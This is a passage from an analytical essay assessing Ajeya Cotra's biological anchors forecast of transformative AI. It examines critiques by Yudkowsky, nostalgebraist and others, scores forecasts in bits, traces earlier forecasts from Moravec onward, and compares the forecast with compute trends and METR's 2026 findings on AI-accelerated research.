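Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor changes the forecast little because that anchor is already near the middle. Under Cotra's growth assumptions, keeping only the short-horizon anchor would put transformative AI about 35 years earlier than keeping only the long-horizon one. Alexander's test shows that the extremes are balanced, but it would give the same result if all six anchors were badly wrong and evenly spaced. He found it hard to tell whether the balance meant the method was working as intended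 or was good luck.

The table also shows that a compute requirement spread over many orders of magnitude gives a wide range of dates only if growth is slow, which limits the charge that any date is possible. At Cotra's growth rate, the choice of anchor can put the date anywhere from 2030 to 2100, but at the measured rate the range is only 2025 to 2037.

The growth rate alone can also move the date by decades. In the 2022 forecasting tournament that asked about some of Cotra's inputs, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) expected much slower growth than she did. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra's model with their inputs gives about a 35% probability of transformative AI by 2070. In the rebuilt mixture, 35% of the probability lies below roughly 10^33 FLOP, so their inputs imply that effective compute grows only about 1.6-fold a year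 on average. At 10.7-fold a year, the same amount becomes affordable in 2030, forty years earlier, with no change to the anchors. The superforecasters did not trust the model's answer either, and their own median probability for 2070 was 3.75%.

The measured rate cannot last for long. Spending on the largest training runs has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, spending of $1 million on a run in 2020 would grow to more than $30 trillion by 2039, about the size of the US economy. Croxton expected energy shortages to become serious at around 10^29 physical FLOP, and data shortages at around 10^30. If physical compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year and stops at 10^30, which it would reach in about 2033, effective compute would by then be close to 10^36 FLOP. The limit would not change the dates for requirements below that level, but only better algorithms could cover the remaining seven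 orders of magnitude up to 10^43. That would take until 2047 if algorithms improve threefold a year, and until the mid-2090s at Cotra's 30% a year. The fast growth since 2020 therefore rules out late dates only for people who think the requirement is in the lower two thirds of the range, or who expect algorithms to keep improving quickly.

### Whether the forecast restates Moore's law

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's conclusion follows from the assumption that Moore's law will continue indefinitely, and that the biology adds detail to it. Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, but in this debate it means the falling price of computation. If computation keeps getting cheaper forever, any finite requirement eventually becomes affordable, even a simulation of all animal evolution.

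Alexander answered in his 2026 review that the forecast also assumes no meteor will hit the Earth, yet nobody would call the forecast a restatement of that assumption. Given continued growth, the model is still needed to calculate when compute will reach the requirement. He also thought AGI was on course to arrive before Moore's law broke down, in which case the assumption of continued growth would hardly have mattered.

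Alexander's answer works for the early dates. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* cites an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, or about 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. The measured growth of effective compute is 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, so cheaper chips account for about an eighth of it. If chip prices had stopped falling in 2020 and everything else had continued, effective compute would reach 10^35.4 FLOP in 2034 instead of 2032.

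The criticism is much stronger for late dates. Between 2052 and 2100, the growth implied by Cotra's forecast is also about 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. Falling prices alone would supply that much if they kept to the same trend. Because spending has reached its ceiling by then, someone who doubts that computation will keep getting cheaper has little reason to accept her probability of nearly 80% by 2100.

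nostalgebraist also made a remark in passing that held up better than the main argument. Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and she had admitted to doing very little research on it. nostalgebraist complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. That input later turned out to contain most of the error in her growth rate.

### Fixed growth rates

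Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the forecast was overconfident. Cotra gave the compute requirement a very wide distribution, but she used single values for inputs such as the halving time of compute prices and the rate of algorithmic progress. Hobbhahn wanted these inputs to have distributions that could change over time. He also expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed, although he had two more years of data than she did.

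Using a fixed growth rate can understate the probability that transformative AI arrives early. The rebuilt mixture gives a 12% probability that it is affordable by 2031 if the growth rate is 3.6 times a year, and 43% if it is 10.7 times a year. A forecaster in 2020 who thought the slower rate four times as likely as the faster one should have answered 18%. That is half again as high as the 12% from the slower rate alone, though the median date would have moved less. Someone deciding whether to prepare for an early arrival needs the probability of one, not just the median date.

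Cotra partly anticipated the problem by discussing which inputs mattered most and giving readers tools to change them. Alexander called this a sensitivity analysis in spirit, but noted that she still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Her discussion did not widen the published distribution, and many readers remember only the median.

Later models used distributions, as Hobbhahn had asked. Epoch AI's interactive model starts from an estimate that algorithms for computer vision improved by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval that begins at 0.244. Over twenty years, the gap between those two rates amounts to about three orders of magnitude. But a distribution only helps if it is wide enough. If Cotra had replaced her 30% a year with a range from 20% to 50%, the range would still have excluded the 200% that followed.

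If Hobbhahn is right, the 2020 forecast was too narrow, contrary to the complaint that it was too wide to be useful. Including uncertainty about growth would have spread the dates further and brought the forecast even closer to one that allows almost any date.

### The efficiency of algorithms in 2020

Schneider-Joseph mainly criticized the starting point rather than the growth rate. The anchors are meant to estimate the compute that transformative AI would need with 2020 algorithms, so Cotra had to judge how those algorithms compared with the brain. By his account, she put them about 2.5 orders of magnitude behind it, give or take one. She drew on Christiano's comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and a graphics chip's operations per watt with the brain's.

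None of these comparisons measures how efficiently a learning algorithm uses its operations. Schneider-Joseph argued that the same method would have given a very similar answer twenty years earlier or later. But over twenty years, an improvement of 30% a year cuts the compute requirement by a factor of about 190, and a threefold yearly improvement cuts it by a factor of 3.5 billion. An allowance of one order of magnitude either way is therefore too small if the method gives nearly the same answer for 2000 and 2020. That answer could be wrong by at least two orders of magnitude, and by more than nine if algorithms have been improving at the recent threefold yearly rate for that long.

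He overstated one detail, because the comparison of chips with brains does depend on the year. A typical processor from 2000 needed roughly a thousand times as much energy per operation as the chip Cotra used. But her model counts hardware progress separately, so that progress does not determine the date of the algorithms.

Alexander replied that Cotra had also looked at how impressive animals are for their number of neurons, which he hoped would avoid some of the difficulty. It would, because comparing an animal with a model trained in 2020 gives some evidence about the algorithms of 2020. But this evidence is informal, because people disagree about which abilities of a bee or a mouse a model has to match. Alexander repeated the criticism in *Open Thread 422* (2026) and asked people who knew the forecast better than he did whether everyone had missed it.

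If Schneider-Joseph is right, an error in this judgement would move all the anchors that depend on it up or down together, so spreading the weight over several of them would not reduce the error. An error of three orders of magnitude would move their dates by about three years at the measured rate of growth, and by about nine years at the rate implied by Cotra's forecast for 2031 to 2052.

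## What the forecast rules out, and how earlier failures were handled

Critics also object that nothing could refute the 2020 forecast, because it allows almost any arrival date. They are largely right about the anchors, which overlap so much that even the arrival of transformative AI would do little to show which one was correct. But they are not right about the rest of the forecast, because Cotra committed to figures for prices, spending and algorithms that anyone could check within a few years.

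### Forbidden dates and rationed probability

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory is more informative the more it rules out. "It will rain here tomorrow" is more informative than "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow", which is true whatever the weather. By this standard, the log-uniform prior is bolder than Cotra's forecast. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold every year, the prior rules out any arrival after 2056. Cotra's forecast allows arrival in any year of the century and gives about a 20% chance that it comes later or never.

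Popper recognised that probabilistic claims don't fit his criterion neatly. A fair coin could land heads a hundred times in a row, so that result doesn't contradict the claim that the coin is fair. He therefore proposed that scientists treat extremely improbable results as refutations. This works for coins because anyone can toss them again, but the first arrival of transformative AI can't be repeated. Cotra's forecast also doesn't make arrival in any part of the century improbable enough to count as a refutation.

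But spreading a forecast over more years leaves less probability for each, because the probabilities must add up to 100%. The log score measures this disadvantage in bits. It is the base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A probability of 50% scores −1, 25% scores −2, and zero scores minus infinity, which amounts to refuting the forecast. Forecasters also get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance expects a score of −0.88 bits if they say 70%, but −1.10 if they exaggerate and say 90%.

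The statistician I. J. Good proposed this rule in 1952. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes a forecast Good made in the 1960s, that it was "more probable than not" that an "ultraintelligent machine" would exist before the end of the twentieth century. If he meant 51%, his penalty under the rule is 1.03 bits, barely more than for a wrong guess about a coin toss. If he had said 99%, it would have been 6.6 bits.

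### Scoring three arrival dates

Spread evenly within each period, the probability implied by Cotra's three dates is roughly 0.9% a year until 2031, 1.9% a year from 2031 to 2052, and 0.6% a year from 2052 to 2100. The log-uniform prior with 3.6-fold growth implies 2.8% a year until 2056 and zero afterwards.

| Arrival in | Cotra's probability | Cotra's score (bits) | Prior's probability | Prior's score (bits) |
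|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.9% | −6.8 | 2.8% | −5.2 |
| 2045 | 1.9% | −5.7 | 2.8% | −5.2 |
| 2070 | 0.6% | −7.3 | 0 | Minus infinity |

The prior scores better than Cotra's forecast for an arrival in 2030 or 2045. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two forecasts should put 75% on the prior after an arrival in 2030, but only 59% after one in 2045. The prior has a hard upper limit at 2056, so an arrival in 2070 would refute it and incur an infinite penalty. Setting aside 10% of the probability and spreading it over the century after 2056 removes that penalty. An arrival in 2070 then scores −10 bits, which is 2.6 bits worse than Cotra's score.

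The prior assumes steady growth, whereas Cotra expected growth to slow, so this comparison is not a fair test of the anchors. In the next table, both forecasts use her slowing growth and assign the same 10% probability to "no anchor is enough". Positive numbers favour Cotra.

| Arrival in | Advantage over the prior (bits) | Advantage over the prior with her low-end cut (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | −1.3 | −0.8 |
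| 2045 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2070 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The prior no longer fails in 2070, and Cotra's forecast now does better in 2045. The largest difference, 1.3 bits, means that one forecast gave the event about two and a half times the probability that the other did. That is weak evidence, and the event will happen only once, so there will be no more results to add to it. By contrast, weather forecasters can tell a good method from a slightly worse one because they get a new result every day.

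Years without transformative AI are also evidence about which forecast is better. If it has not arrived by 2031, an outcome with a 90% probability under Cotra's forecast and 69% under the steady-growth prior, that will favor Cotra's forecast by about 0.4 bits.

### What anyone can check before arrival

Ordinary data can disprove any of Cotra's assumptions about the price of computation, spending on training runs and algorithmic progress long before transformative AI arrives. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that the assumption about algorithmic progress has already failed.

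Nobody can check the anchors this way, because the weights are Cotra's degrees of belief and the compute requirement remains unknown until somebody builds the system. Until then, observers can learn only that a certain amount of compute has not been enough. The table applies Bayes' rule to the rebuilt mixture. One column shows the result if effective compute reaches 10^31 FLOP without producing transformative AI, and the other shows the result if transformative AI arrives and turns out to require 10^33 FLOP.

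| Anchor | Weight in 2020 | After failure up to 10^31 FLOP | After success at 10^33 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 2% | 4% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| Genome | 10% | 9% | 14% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 31% | 40% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 18% | 11% |
| Evolution | 10% | 13% | 3% |
| No anchor is enough | 10% | 13% | 0 |

Failures across eight orders of magnitude of compute would change no anchor's weight by more than six percentage points. Even after a success at a known amount of compute, four anchors would each keep more than 10% of the weight, and none would reach 50%. The critics' complaint is justified here, because a requirement of 10^33 FLOP is compatible with a short horizon, a medium horizon or a search over genomes, so the result could not show which biological comparison was right.

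### From Moravec to Cotra

The suspicion that forecasters fit their methods to events afterwards comes from a longer history, which *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* presents as a sequence of three forecasts. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimates that a brain performs 10^13 operations per second and expects strong AI around 2010, when supercomputers will be that fast. In about 2006, someone on the internet adds up the operations of every brain in evolutionary history, gets around 10^43, and concludes that AGI is far away. (Yudkowsky gives no name and says he has forgotten the exact figure.) In 2020, Open Philanthropy counts the operations needed for training. Each later forecaster explains that the previous one measured the wrong quantity.

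In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) described how his estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain changed over three decades. In the early 1970s he compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and got 10^12 operations per second. He thought an effort like the Apollo programme could supply that much in about ten years. For his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, he started from the retina, whose edge and motion detection would take a computer about 10^9 operations per second. Scaling up by the number of neurons gave 10^13 for the whole brain. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

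The table adds a forecast by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which the dialogue also includes.

| Forecast | What the forecaster counted | Operations | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | Switching in one brain | 10^12 per second | About ten years, with an Apollo-sized effort |
| Moravec, 1988 | The retina, scaled up by neurons | 10^13 per second | Supercomputer before 2010; cheap computer by 2020 or 2030 |
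| Moravec, 1990s | The retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 per second | $1,000 computer by about 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | One brain | 2 × 10^16 per second | $1,000 computer by 2023 |
| Unnamed, about 2006 | All brains in evolution | About 10^43 in total | Not soon |
| Cotra, 2020 | Training, with one lifetime and all of evolution as the extremes | About 10^35 in total | 2052 |

Readers of the dialogue disputed the 2010 date. In the *Mind Children* sentence that seems to be its source, Moravec predicts only that a $10 million supercomputer would be fast enough before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. One reader thought Moravec expected large effects from AI sometime between those dates. Another skimmed the book and found a forecast that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years, but nothing earlier or more precise. The hardware forecast was fairly accurate.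 Moravec reported that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second. If he did expect human-level AI as soon as such a machine existed, he was wrong, but he may not have predicted that in the book.

Moravec's later revision shows how hard it is to tell whether a forecaster has learned from new evidence or adjusted the inputs to preserve the conclusion. Between *Mind Children* and the 1990s, his estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold, but his forecast date hardly moved because the price of computing had also fallen faster than he expected. Each change had its own justification, though a suspicious reader would notice that they cancelled out.

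By Popper's test, changing a theory after a failure is legitimate if the new version is easier to test, and suspect if the change only protects the theory. Forecasters had a good reason to switch from estimating the computation needed to run a brain to estimating the computation needed to train one. In 1988, programmers wrote a chess program and ran it, and networks with more than a few layers did not learn well. Even in 2007, the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models, because nobody had a standard way to turn far more computation into better answers. Forecasters learned only later that training could take millions or billions of times as much computation as running the finished model. Yudkowsky tells this history himself to argue that the next change of method will be just as hard to foresee.

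The new version, however, was harder to refute by date. A forecast that AI will arrive with the first brain-speed supercomputer can fail within a generation, but Cotra used the two older quantities, one brain's computation and all of evolution's, as the ends of a distribution and gave some probability to everything in between. Others had faced such a range before. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where one minority thought the largest computers were within three orders of magnitude of the brain, while another thought they might be ten orders short. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years until computers matched the brain. At the rate Moravec had once charted for transistors, a hundredfold fall in cost every decade, it would take 35 years to cover the seven orders between the two minorities.

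Yudkowsky thinks no biological quantity would help forecast AGI. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks computation seems a better guide only because people know how differently brains and chips use energy, but not yet how differently they use computation.

Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if AI improved systematically as it used more power for computation, if it showed insect-like abilities at roughly insect-like power, and if no better measure were available. He thought computation met the equivalent conditions. This is a good answer to the 20-watt argument because it names observations that would make one measure better than another. But the best-supported condition, that AI improves with more computation, concerns only computers and doesn't depend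 on any count of synapses.

Karnofsky also denied that being grouped with Moravec was an embarrassment. He took Moravec's 1988 forecast as 2010 to 2020 and compared it with the common assumption that human-level AI was too remote to think about. If transformative AI comes around 2060, Karnofsky's own median, Moravec will have allowed at most 32 years for something that took 72. Karnofsky considered that impressive for a technology with no roadmap, and thought it would look even better if AI came as early as Yudkowsky seemed to expect. This defends Moravec against people who expected nothing for centuries, but it doesn't show that counting the brain's operations made his forecast good, because anyone who guessed "a few decades" in 1988 would get the same credit.

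### Thirty years away

Yudkowsky also distrusted the 2020 median because it fit a rule he calls Platt's law, after the writer Charles Platt. By this rule, every AI forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. He cites Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

Vinge reports something different. Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the last thirty years. Vinge did seem to worry about a date that keeps receding, because he added that he wanted to avoid "a relative-time ambiguity". He then gave Platt a forecast that could fail, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

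The examples fit thirty years only loosely. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander counts 22 years for both Moravec and Kurzweil, 30 for Vinge and 32 for Cotra.

A larger set of forecasts gives mixed support for Platt's law. Matthew Barnett took past predictions collected by the research group AI Impacts and plotted the predicted year against the year each prediction was made. Under Platt's law, the points would lie along a line that rises by one year per year and stays thirty years ahead. The line would be flat if forecasters had a sound method for finding a fixed date. Barnett thought the law held up well for something proposed half in jest. Karnofsky doubted that a line fitted to the points would be close to Platt's, and expected it to put the typical forecast made in 2020 more than thirty years ahead.

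Barnett then ran an ordinary least-squares regression, which fits the line with the smallest total squared error, and agreed with him. Because a few very distant dates can strongly influence this method, Barnett also tried leaving out every prediction later than 2100, a choice he called arbitrary. The fit to Platt's law improved, and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. But removing the most distant dates is bound to make the remaining forecasts look closer together, so the second result only weakly supports the law.

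Alexander thought that forecasts had receded by roughly a year per year since 1960, though not clearly since 1980. He added that forecasts must have some typical distance into the future, and that finding one proves little. Receding dates do not by themselves show bias either. Someone who knew only that every year since 1956 had passed without success could apply Laplace's rule of succession. Their median forecast would have been 33 years away at the end of 1988 and 65 years away at the end of 2020, receding faster than Platt's law predicts.

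Karnofsky reported that his own median was 40 years away, and that he knew several people whose medians, based on their own readings of the report, were 15 years or less. The report therefore did not push everyone towards thirty years, which answers that charge but strengthens another. If careful readers can use the same report to support both 15 and 40 years, their forecasts depend heavily on their own judgement.

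### How adjustable the forecast is

In the dialogue, the character for Open Philanthropy says the model already allows for better algorithms, with compute requirements halving every two to three years. Yudkowsky answers that he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" had made the result come out at exactly thirty years. Readers disagreed about how seriously he meant this. Kokotajlo took it as a real argument that the model could produce many dates and that unconscious bias had determined which one was chosen. Another commenter, who had written a reconstruction of Yudkowsky's reasoning, thought it was a quip and noted that the main argument would survive without Platt's law, which takes up very little of a 20,000-word text.

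Alexander illustrated the danger with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. Because the moon travels through space, the scientist assumes that ships will too once they are as large as the moon. The longest ships reached 100 metres around 1843 and 200 metres in 1858, a doubling time of 15 years, which the scientist cautiously raises to 18. The scientist takes the moon to be 350,000 metres across, so ships need 10.8 more doublings, which gives 2052, the same year as Cotra's forecast. Alexander remarked that fudging the numbers was fun and easy. A 15-year doubling time gives 2020, while keeping 18 years but using the moon's true diameter, which is about ten times larger, gives around 2110.

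The halving time that Yudkowsky mocked affects the forecast less than the weights on the anchors do. Over the 32 years to 2052, halving the compute requirement every two years cuts it by 4.8 orders of magnitude, and halving it every three years cuts it by 3.2. At the growth rate implied by Cotra's dates for that period, that difference moves the forecast by about five years. Keeping only the short-horizon anchor moves the median to 2039, and keeping only the long-horizon one moves it to 2074.

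Alexander tested the spreadsheet by changing the weights, cutting maximum spending from 1% to 0.1% of national output, slowing economic growth, speeding up algorithms and slowing the fall in chip prices. The median moved only to about 2065, which he took as a sign of stability. But faster algorithms bring the date forward, while lower spending and more expensive chips push it back, so his changes partly cancelled out. A forecaster who wanted a particular date would choose changes that all moved it in the same direction.

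One protection against tuning is to test the model on the past. Yudkowsky calculated that if the compute needed for a given result halved every two to three years, AI would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers using 2006 methods should then have been able to match any 2021 result with 50 times the compute, and to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much compute as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players. He found this absurd. The character representing Open Philanthropy in his essay insists that the model fits the past very well and would also have pointed to around 2050 if run in earlier years. Yudkowsky replies that with hindsight someone can always pick a trend that held.

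Evidence from chess supports part of what each side said. *Biological Anchors* quotes Christiano's comparison of Fritz, which won the 1995 computer championship, with a modern program. The modern program could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computation Fritz used. Over twenty years, that means the computation needed halved every three and a half years, more slowly than Cotra assumed. But the old software basically cannot reach the 2015 standard of play with any amount of computation. The rate of progress therefore depends on the level of performance the forecaster chooses, and that choice is one of the informal parameters Yudkowsky distrusted.

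The commenter who had reconstructed his reasoning complained more broadly, in reply to Karnofsky, that the report makes many assumptions and derives "far less than was assumed", which the commenter called the opposite of compression. Good theories explain a lot from a few assumptions, as when a few laws of motion yield the paths of all the planets. Karnofsky conceded that the argument needs shared premises and a lot of guesswork, but he thought the premises were reasonable and useful to people who had never considered the biology.

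The commenter has the better case on the median date, because Cotra's six distributions and seven weights shift that date by only about a year for someone who shares her other assumptions.

### The demand for bold predictions

At one point in the dialogue, Humbali falls back on the claim that Moravec had perhaps at least shown that AGI is unlikely with 10^7 operations per second and hard to avoid with 10^19. Yudkowsky answers that with ranges so wide, a forecaster is more likely to be right by coincidence. Such a hit also earns little under the log score. An even spread over those twelve orders of magnitude gives each one about 8%, so the forecaster gets the score for 8% wherever in the range the answer falls.

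Yudkowsky argues that anyone with a model good enough to predict AGI in a year like 2050 should also be able to make bold predictions about the nearer future. His Open Philanthropy character replies that a wide distribution doesn't claim to time AGI precisely, so it doesn't need such predictions to support it. The character adds that Yudkowsky must also have a median, at least implicitly, and asks why the same demand doesn't apply to him. Yudkowsky answers that he hasn't tried to work out a median, and that whatever probabilities he acts on are intuitive and probably not very good.

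The reply is fair, since a weak claim needs little evidence, but it concedes the critics' point that the forecast is a weak claim. Open Philanthropy could have given a stronger reply by pointing to Cotra's bold prediction in 2020 that there would be a billion-dollar training run by 2025. The most expensive runs at the time cost a few million dollars at most. But Cotra based that prediction on spending trends, not on the anchors.

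The brain comparison offers an early test, because animals with small brains should be easier to match than people. Moravec wrote in 2004 that robot vehicles with about 10^9 operations per second had the brainpower of a guppy. Yudkowsky argued that if such comparisons worked, supercomputers should already be better at matching the agility and vision of spiders. Karnofsky's conditions for trusting a measure suggest that he thought AI had become insect-like at about the right time. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky could draw opposite conclusions from the same record because nobody had settled in advance which of a spider's abilities a machine had to match.

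Vinge came closer to what Yudkowsky asked for. Besides his limits of 2005 and 2030, he listed signs to expect on the way, such as machines taking over increasingly high-level work. He also said that if the forecast failed, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up".

Yudkowsky had once been just as definite. In 1999 he wrote that the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human control was 2020, and that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. He now says that being plainly wrong helped him learn, and that he could have avoided being plainly wrong by giving a dignified, wide distribution around the same bad median. By 2021 he declined to name years because he thought doing so harmed his thinking. Alexander found one exception, when Yudkowsky offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely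 seriously. If that offer is read as a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2030, it would score −1 bit whether or not the AI arrived by then. Cotra's 9% for the same period would score −3.5 bits if it did and −0.1 if it did not.

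## What the years since 2020 have tested

Developers have now covered about six of the twenty orders of magnitude in the disputed range, and AI has not yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. This slightly favours Cotra's forecast over the log-uniform prior. After accounting for this evidence, the two give nearly the same predictions for the next few years.

### Where the largest training runs stand

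The largest known training run produced Grok 4, a model xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts the run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as much computation as 500 human brains do in 32 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of the most advanced language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the 3.6-fold growth in Alexander's review.

The anchors assume 2020 algorithms, so the comparison needs effective compute. If algorithms improved threefold a year, those of 2025 were 3^5, or 243, times as efficient as those of 2020:

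5 × 10^26 FLOP × 243 = 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

Starting from 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and multiplying by 10.7 each year for six years gives 10^29.2 FLOP, nearly the same. The table uses 10^29.2 for effective compute and 10^26.7 for raw compute. Its last column comes from the rebuilt mixture.

| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | Orders still to go, raw | Orders still to go, effective | Share of the anchor's distribution below 10^29.2 |
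|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 1.3 | Passed by 1.2 | 53% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 27% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 6.8 | 4.3 | 14% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 7.8 | 5.3 | 10% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 11.3 | 8.8 | 2% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 14.3 | 11.8 | Under 1% |

Of the biological anchors' medians, training runs have passed only the lifetime anchor's. The raw lifetime count of 10^24 FLOP, which Cotra never believed, is too low by at least five orders of magnitude of effective compute.

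### What six orders of magnitude rule out

If the lowest 6.2 of the log-uniform prior's twenty orders of magnitude have turned out not to be enough, 31% of its probability has been ruled out. All the probability is now spread evenly over the remaining 13.8 orders, so the next four have a 29% chance of containing the requirement. The table shows the same calculation for the other versions of the prior and for the rebuilt mixture.

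| Distribution | Ruled out so far | Next four orders, as seen in 2020 | Next four orders, as seen now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 31% | 20% | 29% |
| Log-uniform, 10% for "no anchor is enough" | 28% | 18% | 25% |
| The same with Cotra's low-end cut | 21% | 20% | 25% |
| Anchored distribution | 13% | 23% | 26% |

The anchored distribution started with more probability on these four orders. The prior has caught up because it lost more probability on the orders below them. The last three rows now give practically the same answer for the next four orders, which would take until about 2030 to cover at the measured growth rate.

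The failures are weak evidence for Cotra's distribution, which gave them a probability of 87%, compared with 72% under the prior with the 10% allowance. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two should now put about 55% on Cotra's, or 52% if the prior includes her low-end cut.

Half of the remaining probability lies below 10^36.4 FLOP in the anchored distribution and below 10^37.2 FLOP in the prior with the 10% allowance. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, it will reach those levels in about 2033 and 2034 respectively. Six years without success have raised both estimates of the requirement, but this has delayed the dates by much less than faster growth has brought them forward.

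The figure of 10^29.2 could be too low. In September 2024, developers began to release reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. If a year of 10.7-fold growth used to add 6 points, the extra 8 points a year would be equivalent to nearly three more orders of magnitude by late 2026, which would put the best systems near 10^32 FLOP. This conversion is crude, and part of the gain comes from using more compute on every answer instead of on training. But if it is roughly right, the chance that the next four orders of magnitude are enough rises to 36% for the anchored distribution and 30% for the prior.

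### Whether present systems count as transformative

All of these figures assume that nobody has yet trained a transformative system. That is clearly true by Cotra's economic standard, under which such a system would raise world growth to about 30% a year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annual revenue by July 2026, about a thousandth of the world economy.

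The abilities of these systems are harder to dismiss. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open problems. Todd reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 94% that same month, up from 40% at the end of 2025.

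A model trained in 2026 might prove transformative only after companies have spent several years reorganising around it. The elimination would then have wrongly ruled out the order of magnitude of compute that was sufficient. Keeping the most recent order of magnitude open reduces the probability ruled out from 28% to 23% for the prior with the 10% allowance, and from 13% to 9% for the anchored distribution.

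Cotra also lowered her bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, provided that this made AI progress many times faster, because the resulting systems could then automate the rest.

The best evidence on that bar comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. According to a summary by Globaia, METR ruled out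 faster growth in training compute as the cause, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger change in research. On Alexander's figures, physical compute adds 0.56 orders of magnitude a year and algorithms add 0.48. To double the total without more compute, algorithms must add about 1.5 orders a year, roughly three times as much as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, carries a similar calculation further:

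1. Better algorithms must arrive two to three times as fast as before.
2. Finding them takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute is unchanged, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
3. Researchers have also been using up the easier ideas faster, so keeping up the pace now takes more, perhaps ten times the old amount of labour.

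Staff at Anthropic estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, which fits, though people judge their own productivity poorly. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Even so, a doubling is not manyfold, and in Globaia's summary the gain comes mainly from AI that assists researchers. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Present systems therefore seem to fall short of the 2022 bar as well as the 2020 one. They may not do so for long: Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists among METR's conclusions that it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

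If the systems of 2026 count but those of 2025 did not, the requirement lay between about 10^28.2 and 10^29.2 FLOP. The anchored distribution gave that range a probability of 4.2%, and the prior gave it 4.5%. Whether present systems count therefore greatly affects how good Cotra's dates look, but hardly affects whether the anchors did better than the ignorance prior.

METR's finding affects how soon success is likely under both forecasts. If effective compute across the industry grew at twice the measured rate, the next four orders of magnitude would take two years instead of four, and the roughly one-in-four chance of success would apply to 2028. At 1.4 times the measured rate, the same growth would take nearly three years.

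### How Cotra changed her forecast

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that Cotra's own median had moved to about 2040 by 2022. Her main reason was the lower bar of speeding up AI research, since automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them. The lower bar also led her to put more weight on short horizons. She had expected a transformative model to need to learn unfamiliar skills quickly, which might require long training tasks, but a model that only had to speed up AI research might not need that ability. She had seen little evidence that quick learning had become easier to train.

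The new probabilities rose by nearly four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, then by one point a year until 2050. Readers found such a sharp change in the yearly increase suspicious. Cotra answered that spending on training was rising quickly from a low base and could not keep doing so for decades. One reader agreed that spending growth would slow, but replied that her numbers made sense only for someone fairly sure this would happen right around 2040. Her view of investment thus largely determined the shape of her forecast.

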